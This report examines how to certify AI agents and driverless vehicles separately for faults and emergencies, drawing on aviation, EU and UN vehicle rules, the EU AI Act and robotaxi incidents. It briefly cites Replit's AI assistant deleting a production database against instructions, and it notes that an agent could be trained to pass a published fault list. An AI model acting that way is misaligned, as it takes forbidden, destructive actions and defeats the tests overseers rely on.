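# Certifying How AI Systems Behave Under Faults and Emergencies Separately from Their Routine Performance

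## Off-nominal conditions and what an approval certifies

An approval is a decision that people may use a system for a stated purpose. A regulator makes one when it allows a type of driverless vehicle on the road, a company when it buys an AI system for its customers to use, and a developer when it releases a model. Some sectors require formal certification, according to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). In other sectors, the buyer or the developer decides.

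Much of the evidence for approval decisions comes from ordinary work, when everything around the system is functioning. A system that does its daily tasks well may still respond badly when a tool breaks, a sensor fails or an emergency begins. It is an open question whether an approver should test such conditions separately, with a pass mark that good everyday results cannot offset.

### Routine and off-nominal conditions

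Routine conditions, which engineers also call nominal, are the ones a system normally works in. Off-nominal conditions depart from these because they are rare, anomalous or involve a failure. For a driverless car, dry daytime traffic is routine and a failed front camera is off-nominal.

NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012), a draft that the agency had not yet approved, divides off-nominal states into anomalous, degraded and failed. It defines an anomaly as unexpected performance and a failure as unacceptable performance. For example, a radio that runs warmer than predicted but still transmits is anomalous, while one that stops transmitting has failed.

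A condition can be off-nominal when nothing has broken. In the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the terms for approving driverless vehicles in the European Union, heavy rain and low sun that dazzles the cameras belong to the "critical scenarios", and component failures form a class of their own. Nor does every failure bring on an emergency. Under the same definitions a vehicle may continue in normal operation after a failure, provided that the minimum level of safety still holds. (The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*; these definitions are the 2022 ones.)

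The operational design domain is the set of conditions that a system's makers designed it for. In an example from the National Academies, a driver-assistance system might have a domain of freeways in daylight and good weather. Conditions can become off-nominal when the system leaves its domain, which can happen within minutes if fog forms. A sensor can also fail at noon on a clear day, well inside the domain, so a promise to stay within it does not remove the need to test for faults. That promise is also hard to keep, because the system has to detect that it has left the domain, and if it relies on machine learning to recognize fog or rain, it will sometimes be wrong.

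### Faults, failures and safe states

A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a failure. A failure occurs when a system or component stops doing what its makers intended. A corroded brake line is a fault, and the failure comes when the driver presses the pedal and the car does not slow.

These definitions follow the European regulation, and usage elsewhere varies. In a requirement for spacecraft, NASA uses "fault" more broadly, for any undesired state of the system, so every failure is also a fault. It does so because the spacecraft has to alert its crew to faults, and alerts triggered only by actual malfunctions would miss some of them. Under either definition, there can be an interval between the fault and the harm, and much of an off-nominal test examines what the system does in that interval.

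A system that cannot continue operating can move to a safe state, a condition in which further harm is unlikely. ISO (2018), the international standards body, gives an example in its vocabulary for road vehicles. A system compares two temperature sensors, treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault, and switches to a safe state. In the same example, ISO shows that this protection can fail if both sensors go wrong in the same direction, because their readings stay less than 5 °C apart and the system continues with two false readings.

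For a driverless car, the safe state is a stable stop, but some tasks have no equivalent. NASA observes that a spacecraft usually has to keep operating through a failure during launch, docking and orbit insertion, because shutting down to protect itself halfway into orbit insertion may lose the mission. An approver therefore has to determine the safe state for each task rather than assume that it is always to stop.

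### Agents and their tools

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists modifying code and managing databases as typical jobs. A tool call is a single request from the model to a piece of software, such as a query to a flight database, and it normally returns an answer.

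Imagine an airline that lets an AI agent handle bookings. When a customer asks for a later flight, the agent calls a search tool, reads the list of free seats, calls the payment tool and then calls the tool that issues the ticket. Any of these calls can go wrong. The payment tool may take the money and then time out before confirming, and an agent that tries again will charge the customer twice. A reasonable safe state would be to make no further charges or refunds and pass the request to a member of staff with a note of what has happened.

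### NASA's table of behaviors

The payment timeout is a condition the agent encounters, while the double charge is the agent's behavior. NASA's *Off Nominal Testing*, a guidance page for the agency's software engineers, covers behaviors that nobody expected or intended. These tend to appear when out-of-range data, an unforeseen sequence of events or a network problem disrupts a system. NASA sorts behavior by whether the system functions correctly and whether engineers wrote the behavior into the requirements.

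| | In the requirements | Not in the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| **Functioning** | Good behavior | Good surprise |
| **Not functioning** | Bug or defect | Bad surprise |

Only good behavior counts as nominal, meaning behavior that works and that an engineer can trace to a requirement or design document. A bug is also traceable, since the documents specify what the system should have done instead.

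A good surprise is useful, working behavior that no document mentions. NASA's example is a back door that helps developers and testers but can become a security weakness. A later developer may also remove undocumented behavior without knowing it was there. Suppose the booking agent checks the ticket record before it retries a payment, although nobody asked it to. The airline benefits from this check but has no assurance that the next version of the model will keep it.

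A bad surprise is harmful behavior that violates no written requirement, such as a program crashing because nobody specified how it should handle a certain error. NASA warns that bad surprises can be more severe than ordinary bugs. Developers of a routine website might ignore them until customers complain, but developers of a spacecraft cannot.

According to NASA, engineers often treat off-nominal behavior as an afterthought. Project documents may omit its causes and the proper reactions, or describe them vaguely, which makes the system much harder to test. For example, a tester who breaks an AI agent's payment tool cannot judge the agent's response without a statement of what it should do next.

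Machine learning probably makes this worse. In traditional design each component has a written functional specification, but the National Academies describe a learned component's specification as a set of training examples. Much of what such a component does under stress will therefore fall in the right-hand column of NASA's table, as behavior without written requirements, and someone has to write those requirements before a passing result can mean anything.

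NASA's handbook advises engineers to design nominal and off-nominal behavior together, and warns that they cannot add fault management to a finished system. This advice concerns design, so evaluators can still score the two separately once the system exists.

### Three designs for an approval

Test results often come from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. For example, a benchmark might contain 500 simulated customer requests whose correct outcomes the testers already know. A system's routine score is its average performance on such tasks when everything around it works as expected.

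A safety case is broader. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The airline's safety case might claim that the agent never charges a card twice for one ticket, and support the claim with test results and the design of the payment step. A draft UN regulation on automated driving relies on this approach, as the law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. Benchmark scores can serve as evidence in a safety case, but somebody still has to decide how they should affect the approval.

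The simplest way to certify a system is to set one pass mark for its average score. Rabanser and colleagues call mean success rate the dominant way to evaluate agents, and grant that it gives developers a clear target. But they object that it counts a harmless formatting error and a deleted file as one failure each. They cite Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a company's production database despite instructions forbidding it.

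A second design keeps the single score but weights mistakes by the harm they do. Rabanser and colleagues' safety score works like this. An AI judge checks every task for breaches of set constraints, such as exposing personal data, and gives the worst breach in a task a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Then

safety score = 1 − (share of tasks with a breach) × (average severity of those breaches).

An agent that commits a low-severity breach in 4% of its tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. An agent that commits a high-severity breach in 1% of its tasks also scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. Although the score weights breaches by severity, an approver who sees only the score cannot tell whether an agent commits frequent minor breaches or occasional severe ones.

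The third design has two tracks, and the system must pass both. One covers routine work. The other, the off-nominal track, tests the system under off-nominal conditions and has its own pass mark, which routine scores cannot offset. Rabanser and colleagues do part of this. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint, arguing that an average would obscure an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. But they include their measure of how well agents cope with broken tools in the overall score. It is one of three components of robustness, which is one of three components of that score, so it has a ninth of the weight and an agent can make up for a poor result elsewhere.

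The National Academies extend separate assessment beyond the two categories of routine and off-nominal performance. They describe a process in which engineers divide the operating domain into scenarios, require much lower error rates where the harm would be greater, and verify performance in every scenario.

### The booking agent in numbers

The invented airline receives 1,000,000 booking requests a year. One in 200 meets an off-nominal condition, so 5,000 are off-nominal and 995,000 are routine. The airline can choose between two agents.

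| Requests handled correctly | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine (995,000) | 975,100 (98%) | 965,150 (97%) |
| Off-nominal (5,000) | 2,000 (40%) | 4,500 (90%) |
| All (1,000,000) | 977,100 (97.7%) | 969,650 (97.0%) |

An approver who goes by the average chooses System A, although it mishandles 3,000 off-nominal requests a year and System B mishandles only 500. Off-nominal requests make up half a percent of the total, so they can't move the average by more than half a percentage point. Even if System A got every one of them wrong, it would average 97.5% and still beat System B. The two averages would be equal if off-nominal conditions affected about 1 request in 51, roughly four times the actual rate. If the airline's benchmark contains no broken tools, the approver sees 98% against 97% and has no sign of any other difference between the systems.

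System A still handles 7,450 more requests correctly over the year, so it is the better product if a mishandled off-nominal request does no more harm than a mishandled routine one. If off-nominal mistakes do more harm, a harm-weighted score could favor either system, depending on how much worse they are. With two tracks and pass marks of, say, 95% for routine requests and 80% for off-nominal ones, System B passes and System A fails, however well it handles routine requests. These pass marks are hypothetical, like the airline, and a real approver would have to justify them.

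This argument assumes that systems like A exist. If agents that did better on routine work also did reliably better in off-nominal conditions, an approver could infer one score from the other, and a second track would add expense but little information. There is some reason to doubt that they would, because the National Academies explain that statistical learning tends to achieve a low overall error rate by doing worse on rare cases in order to do better on common ones, and off-nominal conditions are rare almost by definition. But a more capable model might reason about a broken tool as well as it does about a booking.

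Experiments can test how an agent's performance under faults compares with its routine performance. *BT-Agent* (2026), a study of robot agents, starts from the premise that routine success alone does not show how an agent handles failure. It compares matched conditions with and without deliberate faults, keeping the tasks and the agent's settings the same. Other fault-injection studies of agents from 2026 make similar comparisons. An approver needs to learn from such evidence whether the routine score predicts the off-nominal score and, if it does not, what to do.

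## How existing approval rules treat failures and emergencies

Aviation regulators have long refused to let an airplane's good behavior in ordinary flight make up for a dangerous failure, and they apply the same principle to pilots. Regulators of driverless vehicles have adopted this principle from aviation, but with fewer numerical requirements. The European Union's general law on AI requires resilience to faults but does not specify how to test for it.

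### Aircraft: a permitted probability for each failure

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the main rule for large airplanes in section 25.1309 of its regulations, revised in 2024. The rule applies to failure conditions, meaning the effects that one or more failures have on the airplane and the people aboard. Losing all the cockpit displays is one failure condition, whichever component caused it. The manufacturer lists the failure conditions for each system, classifies them by the harm they could do, and must show that each is rare enough for its class. The FAA's advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B (2024) sets numerical probability limits for the classes, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same limits for the three serious classes.

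| Class | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | May exceed 1 in 100,000 |
| Major | Much heavier crew workload, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | About 1 in a billion or less |

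No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, no matter how improbable the failure is, so a manufacturer cannot let the airplane's safety depend on one part, even a very reliable one. The 2024 revision also covers failures that stay hidden until another failure exposes them. If a hidden failure and a second failure would together be catastrophic, the manufacturer must show that further backup is impractical, keep the probability of the hidden failure to 1 in 1,000 or less, and show that the second failure is remote.

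EASA's guidance explains where one in a billion comes from. Historically there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. The regulators then assumed that an airplane has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, a figure the guidance admits is arbitrary, and shared the allowance equally:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

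Aviation regulators started from a total allowable risk for the airplane and gave each failure condition its own share. A condition that exceeds its share is unacceptable even if the airplane as a whole stays within the total.

Engineers check these limits by combining the failure rates of components. Suppose either of two channels can run a vital function, and each fails about once in 100,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both channels fail in the same one-hour flight is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit. Because the calculation depends on independence, manufacturers have to look for common causes, such as a shared power supply, that could disable both channels.

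For software, the agencies rely on a disciplined development process instead of including a failure rate in this calculation, because programs do not wear out and their errors are present from the day the code is written. Under DO-178C, an industry standard that both agencies accept, software that could contribute to a catastrophic condition belongs to Level A. Its developers must meet the most demanding objectives for tracing code to written requirements and testing it against them.

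Machine learning fits this scheme badly because a learned component has few written requirements to trace. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for developing methods, not a certification standard. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in use. EASA is further along. Its second concept paper on machine learning (2024) covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and asks applicants for quantified limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (*Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07*).

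### Pilots: emergencies as separate items

Section 25.1309 also requires the airplane to warn its crew of unsafe conditions in time for them to act. The outcome of an engine failure therefore depends partly on the pilots, and regulators test them directly on how they handle one.

The FAA divides a pilot's practical test into areas of operation. For private pilots, emergency operations are one area, separate from others such as takeoffs and navigation. Under section 61.43 of the FAA's regulations, an applicant who fails any area fails the whole test, so good landings cannot make up for a mishandled emergency. The applicant can keep credit for the areas already passed by completing the rest within 60 days.

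EASA's rules for airline-type aircraft work similarly. An engine failure during takeoff is a compulsory item in the flight test, and a candidate who fails any item fails the section that contains it. A candidate who fails one section must repeat that section, and a candidate who fails two must repeat the entire test.

Airline pilots in Europe face two recurring checks. Under EASA's standard scheme, a proficiency check covers normal, abnormal and emergency procedures and is valid for six months. A line check covers normal operations on the aircraft and is valid for twelve. Because a pilot needs both, this is the closest existing model for approving a system's routine performance separately from how it handles faults and emergencies. The separate pass mark also doesn't require a known failure rate. The examiner has no figure for how often a pilot would mishandle an engine failure, but tests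 the pilot by creating one, usually in a simulator, and observing the response.

There is evidence that such checks overstate how well pilots handle emergencies. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, put 18 airline pilots through stalls, wind shear and engine failures in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots responded well and similarly when the events came in the form familiar from training, but less appropriately and with wide variation when the same events came unexpectedly. Passing a check on an emergency is therefore good evidence that a pilot can handle it as rehearsed, but weaker evidence that the pilot can handle it in another form.

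### The European Union's rules for driverless vehicles

A driverless vehicle has no crew to take over, so its approval rules have to specify what the vehicle itself does when something fails. The European Commission's 2022 regulation sorts situations into three kinds. Nominal scenarios are reasonably foreseeable, non-critical encounters with other traffic inside the operational design domain. Critical scenarios involve very improbable events or the limits of what the system can perceive and do, and lead to emergency operation. Failure scenarios begin with a failed component. Annex II sets out the performance requirements, with a section for each kind and further sections on leaving the design domain and stopping safely.

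| Section of Annex II | What the vehicle must do | How the authority checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nominal scenarios | Drive the whole trip, keep safe distances, obey traffic rules | Selected functions on a track, overall behavior in real traffic |
| 2. Critical scenarios | Detect a collision risk and brake or steer away | Track tests with set obstacles and maneuvers, plus cases that are hard to perceive |
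| 3. Limits of the design domain | Recognize and anticipate the limits, and stop safely on reaching them | Scenarios at the limits, which testers may create artificially |
| 4. Failure scenarios | Diagnose its own faults and respond safely | A simulated fault in an individual unit |
| 5. Minimal risk maneuver | Come to a standstill in the safest possible place | Testers may induce errors to trigger the maneuver |

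Under Section 4, the vehicle diagnoses the fault and evaluates whether it can still perform the entire driving task. If the fault does not significantly reduce its performance, it must respond safely but may keep driving. If it can no longer perform that task, it must carry out a minimal risk maneuver to reach its safe state. It must also immediately signal a major failure to its passengers, any on-board or remote operator, and other road users, for example with hazard lights. A vehicle with damaged brakes or steering must adapt the maneuver to its remaining performance.

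During the maneuver, the vehicle should aim to slow at no more than 4 m/s². At that limit, a vehicle traveling at 50 km/h stops in about 3.5 seconds and 24 meters. The regulation permits harder braking after a severe failure. After the maneuver, the vehicle may move off only when its self-checks or an operator confirms that the cause of the maneuver is gone.

The regulation sometimes permits in an emergency what it forbids in routine driving. Where no traffic rule applies, a vehicle with standing passengers must normally keep its combined horizontal acceleration at or below 2.4 m/s², but it may exceed this limit in emergency operation. An evaluator who scored every trip for smoothness would penalize a hard stop that saves a pedestrian. The regulation also treats excessive caution as a defect. Tests must confirm that the vehicle does not disrupt traffic by blocking the lane with too many minimal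 risk maneuvers, or brake at more than 5 m/s² for something it could safely drive over, such as a manhole lid.

#### Numbers for traffic, judgment for failures

Some critical scenarios have exact pass marks. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision, meaning the time left before impact at current speeds, is greater than

v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2,

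where v is the closing speed, β the maximum braking, ρ the delay before braking starts and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a vehicle whose passengers are seated and belted, the European Commission sets β at 6 m/s², ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h this comes to 1.39 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. The duty applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. There are also figures for pedestrians. The vehicle has to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h, at any vehicle speed up to 60 km/h, and if the pedestrian was hidden from view it must cut its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

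The rules set no such precise threshold for failure scenarios. The authority simulates a failed unit by applying the output signals that the unit would produce, then checks that the reaction matches the manufacturer's hazard analysis and confirms the safety concept as adequate. The minimum list of track and road tests includes lane keeping, parking and toll stations, but no component failures. Two vehicles could therefore meet the same cut-in threshold but face different failure tests, depending on which units the authority chose and on each manufacturer's hazard analysis.

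The model assessment report covers tests without failures and tests under failure in separate sections, each with its own acceptability criteria, followed by a single final judgment. The form attached to the approval certificate refers to "single failure". This is a limitation because tests that disturb one sensor at a time would not reveal the problem in ISO's example, where two temperature sensors drift in the same direction.

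In a footnote to the regulation, the Commission also suggests 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, as an overall indicative criterion for putting such vehicles on the market. It based the figure on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. One vehicle would have to drive nonstop for over 1,100 years to accumulate those hours, so nobody can verify the figure by test-driving a prototype before approval. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that these lead to an absence of unreasonable risk.

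The Commission's figure of 10⁻⁷ is similar to the total the aviation regulators started from, although theirs covers serious accidents caused by system failures and the Commission's covers deaths from all causes. The aviation regulators divided their total among individual failure conditions. The Commission does not divide its figure, but it partly makes up for this by requiring the manufacturer to show that the system will not raise risk overall compared with manual driving, and that it will not raise risk in any safety-relevant scenario. On a plain reading, very safe motorway driving therefore cannot offset a dangerous response to a failed sensor.

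#### The 2026 amendment

The European Commission's March 2026 amendment left Annex II and the three scenario definitions as they were, but added a separate annex for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The new annex goes further on failures than the original. It lists four tests in which the tester

- interrupts the wireless link between the car and the parking facility,
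- cuts the data connection of a sensor that covers the car's path,
- induces a critical fault in the facility's own equipment, or
- disables a system in the vehicle.

In the wireless test, the tester may have to wait until the system treats the interruption as permanent, because a brief dropout and a lost connection require different responses. If a temporary positioning error makes a car appear to have left its permitted area, another clause lets it continue once it has confirmed its location.

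The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for these tests. The annex requires only that the system react "appropriately" or manage the failure "safely". Even so, manufacturers of parking systems now know which kinds of failure to expect, while manufacturers of driverless shuttles depend more on the authority's choice.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that members voted on identical sets of rules under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognize one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but does not provide for mutual recognition.

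Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice of July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object, and the regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of them do. The earliest it can take effect is therefore the end of January 2027, later than the "one month" given in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has no direct effect on manufacturers. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each party to the 1998 agreement uses its own national process to adopt all or part of such a regulation, and notifies the forum if it cannot.

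Both UN texts separate nominal, critical and failure situations, as the European regulation does. The official guidance of November 13, 2026, summarized by the regulation-tracking service GlobalAutoRegs (2026), is organized by the same categories. But the UN rules attach fewer fixed tests to these categories. Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in the January draft of the global regulation, only general ones such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

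A manufacturer therefore has to give an authority a convincing argument that its vehicle handles failures acceptably. A proposed amendment of June 10, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), is typical of this approach. It concerns the manufacturer's description of how the system responds to failures, whether by falling back to reduced operation, switching to a duplicate or differently designed system, or removing a driving function.

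Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organization, supported the division into situations but objected to the lack of measurable criteria. The draft compares the system with a "competent and careful human driver", and the organization argued that this is insufficient unless regulators say how they will measure it. It also warned that without independent evaluation, a safety case could become a documentation exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides what is safe enough. The lack of measurable criteria is especially important for failures, because regulators can compare ordinary driving with human crash statistics but have no obvious human benchmark for a vehicle that loses half its sensors on a motorway.

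Countries can add their own detail. China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on July 30, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027. It ranks the safe states for cars that drive themselves but expect a person to take over on request. If nobody takes over, the car should aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, but it may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes reaching the roadside unsafe. Authorities can test a ranking like this more easily than a general duty to stop safely.

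### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers AI in many sectors and places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 15 requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that may arise within the system or its environment, including from interaction with people or other systems. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this resilience.

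That description fits a broken tool or a contradictory database well. But Article 15 does not separate routine from failure situations, list faults to test, or specify a safe state. It requires developers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but not performance under faults. A developer could publish 98% accuracy and describe a backup plan without giving buyers any figure for how the system performs when the database returns the wrong record.

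Technical standards could supply the missing tests. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on accuracy and robustness at the Commission's request. A developer who follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply only once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, each developer has to justify its own choice of tests.

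Article 15 was originally to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since entered into force, according to a headline on the page that carries ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The amended Act now sets the date.

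Aircraft and road vehicles fall largely outside Article 15 because the Act leaves them to sectoral laws. The invented airline's booking agent would probably fall outside it too, since ticket sales are not on the high-risk list. Its buyer would have to use a method from another source.

### What carries over to AI agents

The European method of simulating failures transfers almost unchanged to AI agents. A vehicle tester feeds the system the signals that a broken unit would send, and an agent tester can make the payment tool return a timeout. Engineers call this fault injection, which means deliberately introducing a controlled fault to see how a system responds. The booking agent's duties after the timeout also resemble the vehicle's. It should recognize that it does not know whether the customer has paid, decide whether it can safely continue and, if not, move to its safe state until somebody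 has confirmed what happened. It should not hand over every slow payment to a person, just as a car should not stop for every manhole lid.

The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe is useful in a modified form. An airline could configure its payment system to reject a second charge for the same ticket, even if the AI agent requests one. A double charge would then happen only if the agent made a mistake and the payment system also failed to reject it. That second safeguard is ordinary software that engineers can specify and test.

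The probabilities are much harder to transfer to AI systems. Engineers can use years of service records to estimate how often a pump fails, but nobody has comparable records for a new model's judgment. A second copy of the model is also a poor backup. Two pumps with separate power supplies may fail nearly independently, whereas both copies of a model may misread the same confusing message in the same way.

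Vehicle regulators face a version of this problem. Some manufacturers now use one AI model for the entire driving task, from perception to decision. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed in October 2026 that the UN group consider whether such systems need their own requirements, arguing that their decisions are hard to understand and their behavior is hard to reproduce. Testers can still disconnect a camera from such a vehicle, but they can no longer make its perception and planning fail separately.

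An approver can at least separate the part of the risk that resembles hardware from the part that does not:

probability of harm = probability of the fault × probability of a harmful response to it.

Suppose the airline logs one payment timeout in every 2,000 bookings, and the agent charges the customer twice in 4 of 100 injected timeouts. With 1,000,000 bookings a year, the airline should expect 500 timeouts and about 20 double charges. The timeout rate comes from service records, as a pump's failure rate does. The double-charge rate is far less certain because it describes the agent's judgment and is based on only 100 trials. The true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 10%, or 5 to 50 double charges a year, and a new version of the model could change it suddenly.

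The approver can learn that second figure only by creating the emergency, much as a pilot's examiner does. The 747 experiment applies here too, because a developer can train an agent on a published list of faults until it handles each one as rehearsed. The approver therefore needs to vary how the faults appear.

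## Robotaxis: average safety and behavior in emergencies

Driverless taxis are a public-road test of whether a good average safety record implies good behavior in emergencies. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has driven hundreds of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, and its cars crash at a far lower rate than human drivers. Yet they have repeatedly mishandled power cuts, emergency scenes and closed roads. A car from Cruise, a former rival, badly injured a pedestrian while trying to reach a safe state.

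### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The newest independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examines Waymo's driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars covered about 50 million miles and had 64 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, gives the human rate for the same places and years as 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. Waymo's advantage ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, its rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

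The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo's own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
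| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

These figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. IIHS found a similar reduction in injury crashes, 81%, so the result does not depend on Waymo's own analysis.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Human drivers report only about half of their crashes, while robotaxi companies must report even minor ones. The IIHS researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a person would have called the police. They consider this method unsustainable as fleets grow. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate for unreported crashes and weights it by where its cars drive, but it lacks the data to adjust for time of day, and its cities have little snow. The human average also includes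 drunk and tired drivers, so it is easier to beat than a careful driver's record.

Two further limits of Waymo's comparison matter more for emergencies. It covers surface streets but not freeways, and it counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo vehicle. The crash rate therefore doesn't include cases where a robotaxi blocks an ambulance for five minutes or causes two other cars to collide as they swerve around it.

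### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 meters).

When Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month, it explained that its collision-detection software had classified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled out of traffic, as programmed. That would make sense after a minor sideswipe, but it was dangerous with a person under the car. Cruise changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar crash. California had already suspended Cruise's permits. According to a paper from the California State Assembly, the company lost both its permit to carry the public and its permit to test without a human operator.

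Pulling over was the car's minimal risk maneuver, to use the European term. The maneuver worked, but the car performed it based on a wrong diagnosis. A test that triggered the maneuver on an empty track would not have revealed the problem.

A crash rate would not reveal it either. Waymo's method, for example, counts each crash once and records the worst injury anyone suffers in it. That method would not separate this crash's first impact, which another driver set in motion, from the dragging, which the Cruise car caused by itself. The crash also cannot be compared with Cruise's average record, because there is no crash rate for Cruise. IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles, but only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage.

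### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a power outage hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights at major intersections. Torres (2025) reported that Waymo cars stopped in the middle of rides, and that videos showed several standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. But a car sometimes requests confirmation before it proceeds. The power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in traffic for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

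During the power cut, Waymo paused its service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began sending the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency plans and update its training for first responders.

A backlog can form quickly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a fleet of 1,000 cars relies on remote staff who can answer 200 requests an hour. On an ordinary day the cars send 100 requests an hour and rarely wait. A power cut raises this to 1,000 an hour. In the first 15 minutes, 250 requests arrive and the staff answer 50, leaving 200 cars standing in the road. The next car to send a request will wait an hour. If a tester had taken one of these cars to a single dark signal on an ordinary day, the car would have received its confirmation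 promptly and passed.

Before Waymo published its account, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor management of the queue might have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the software treats each car as independent. He added that a power cut could disable wireless communications and leave the cars with no remote help, a possibility that Waymo's account does not mention.

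### Emergency scenes and closed roads

In a letter to developers on July 8, 2026, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders over the previous several months. Some had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognize flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency", safety engineers' term for a design that cannot handle a situation even though nothing has broken. It rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and summoned developers to meetings by the end of the month to present their solutions.

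The letter gives no causes for individual incidents. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance publication, noted that NHTSA identified neither the incidents nor the companies that received the letter. An approver therefore cannot tell whether the cars failed to detect the emergency scenes or detected them and responded badly, and the two problems need different tests. Leong (2026) reported in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* that first responder leaders had told regulators that driverless fleets' performance, particularly Waymo's, seemed to be "backsliding".

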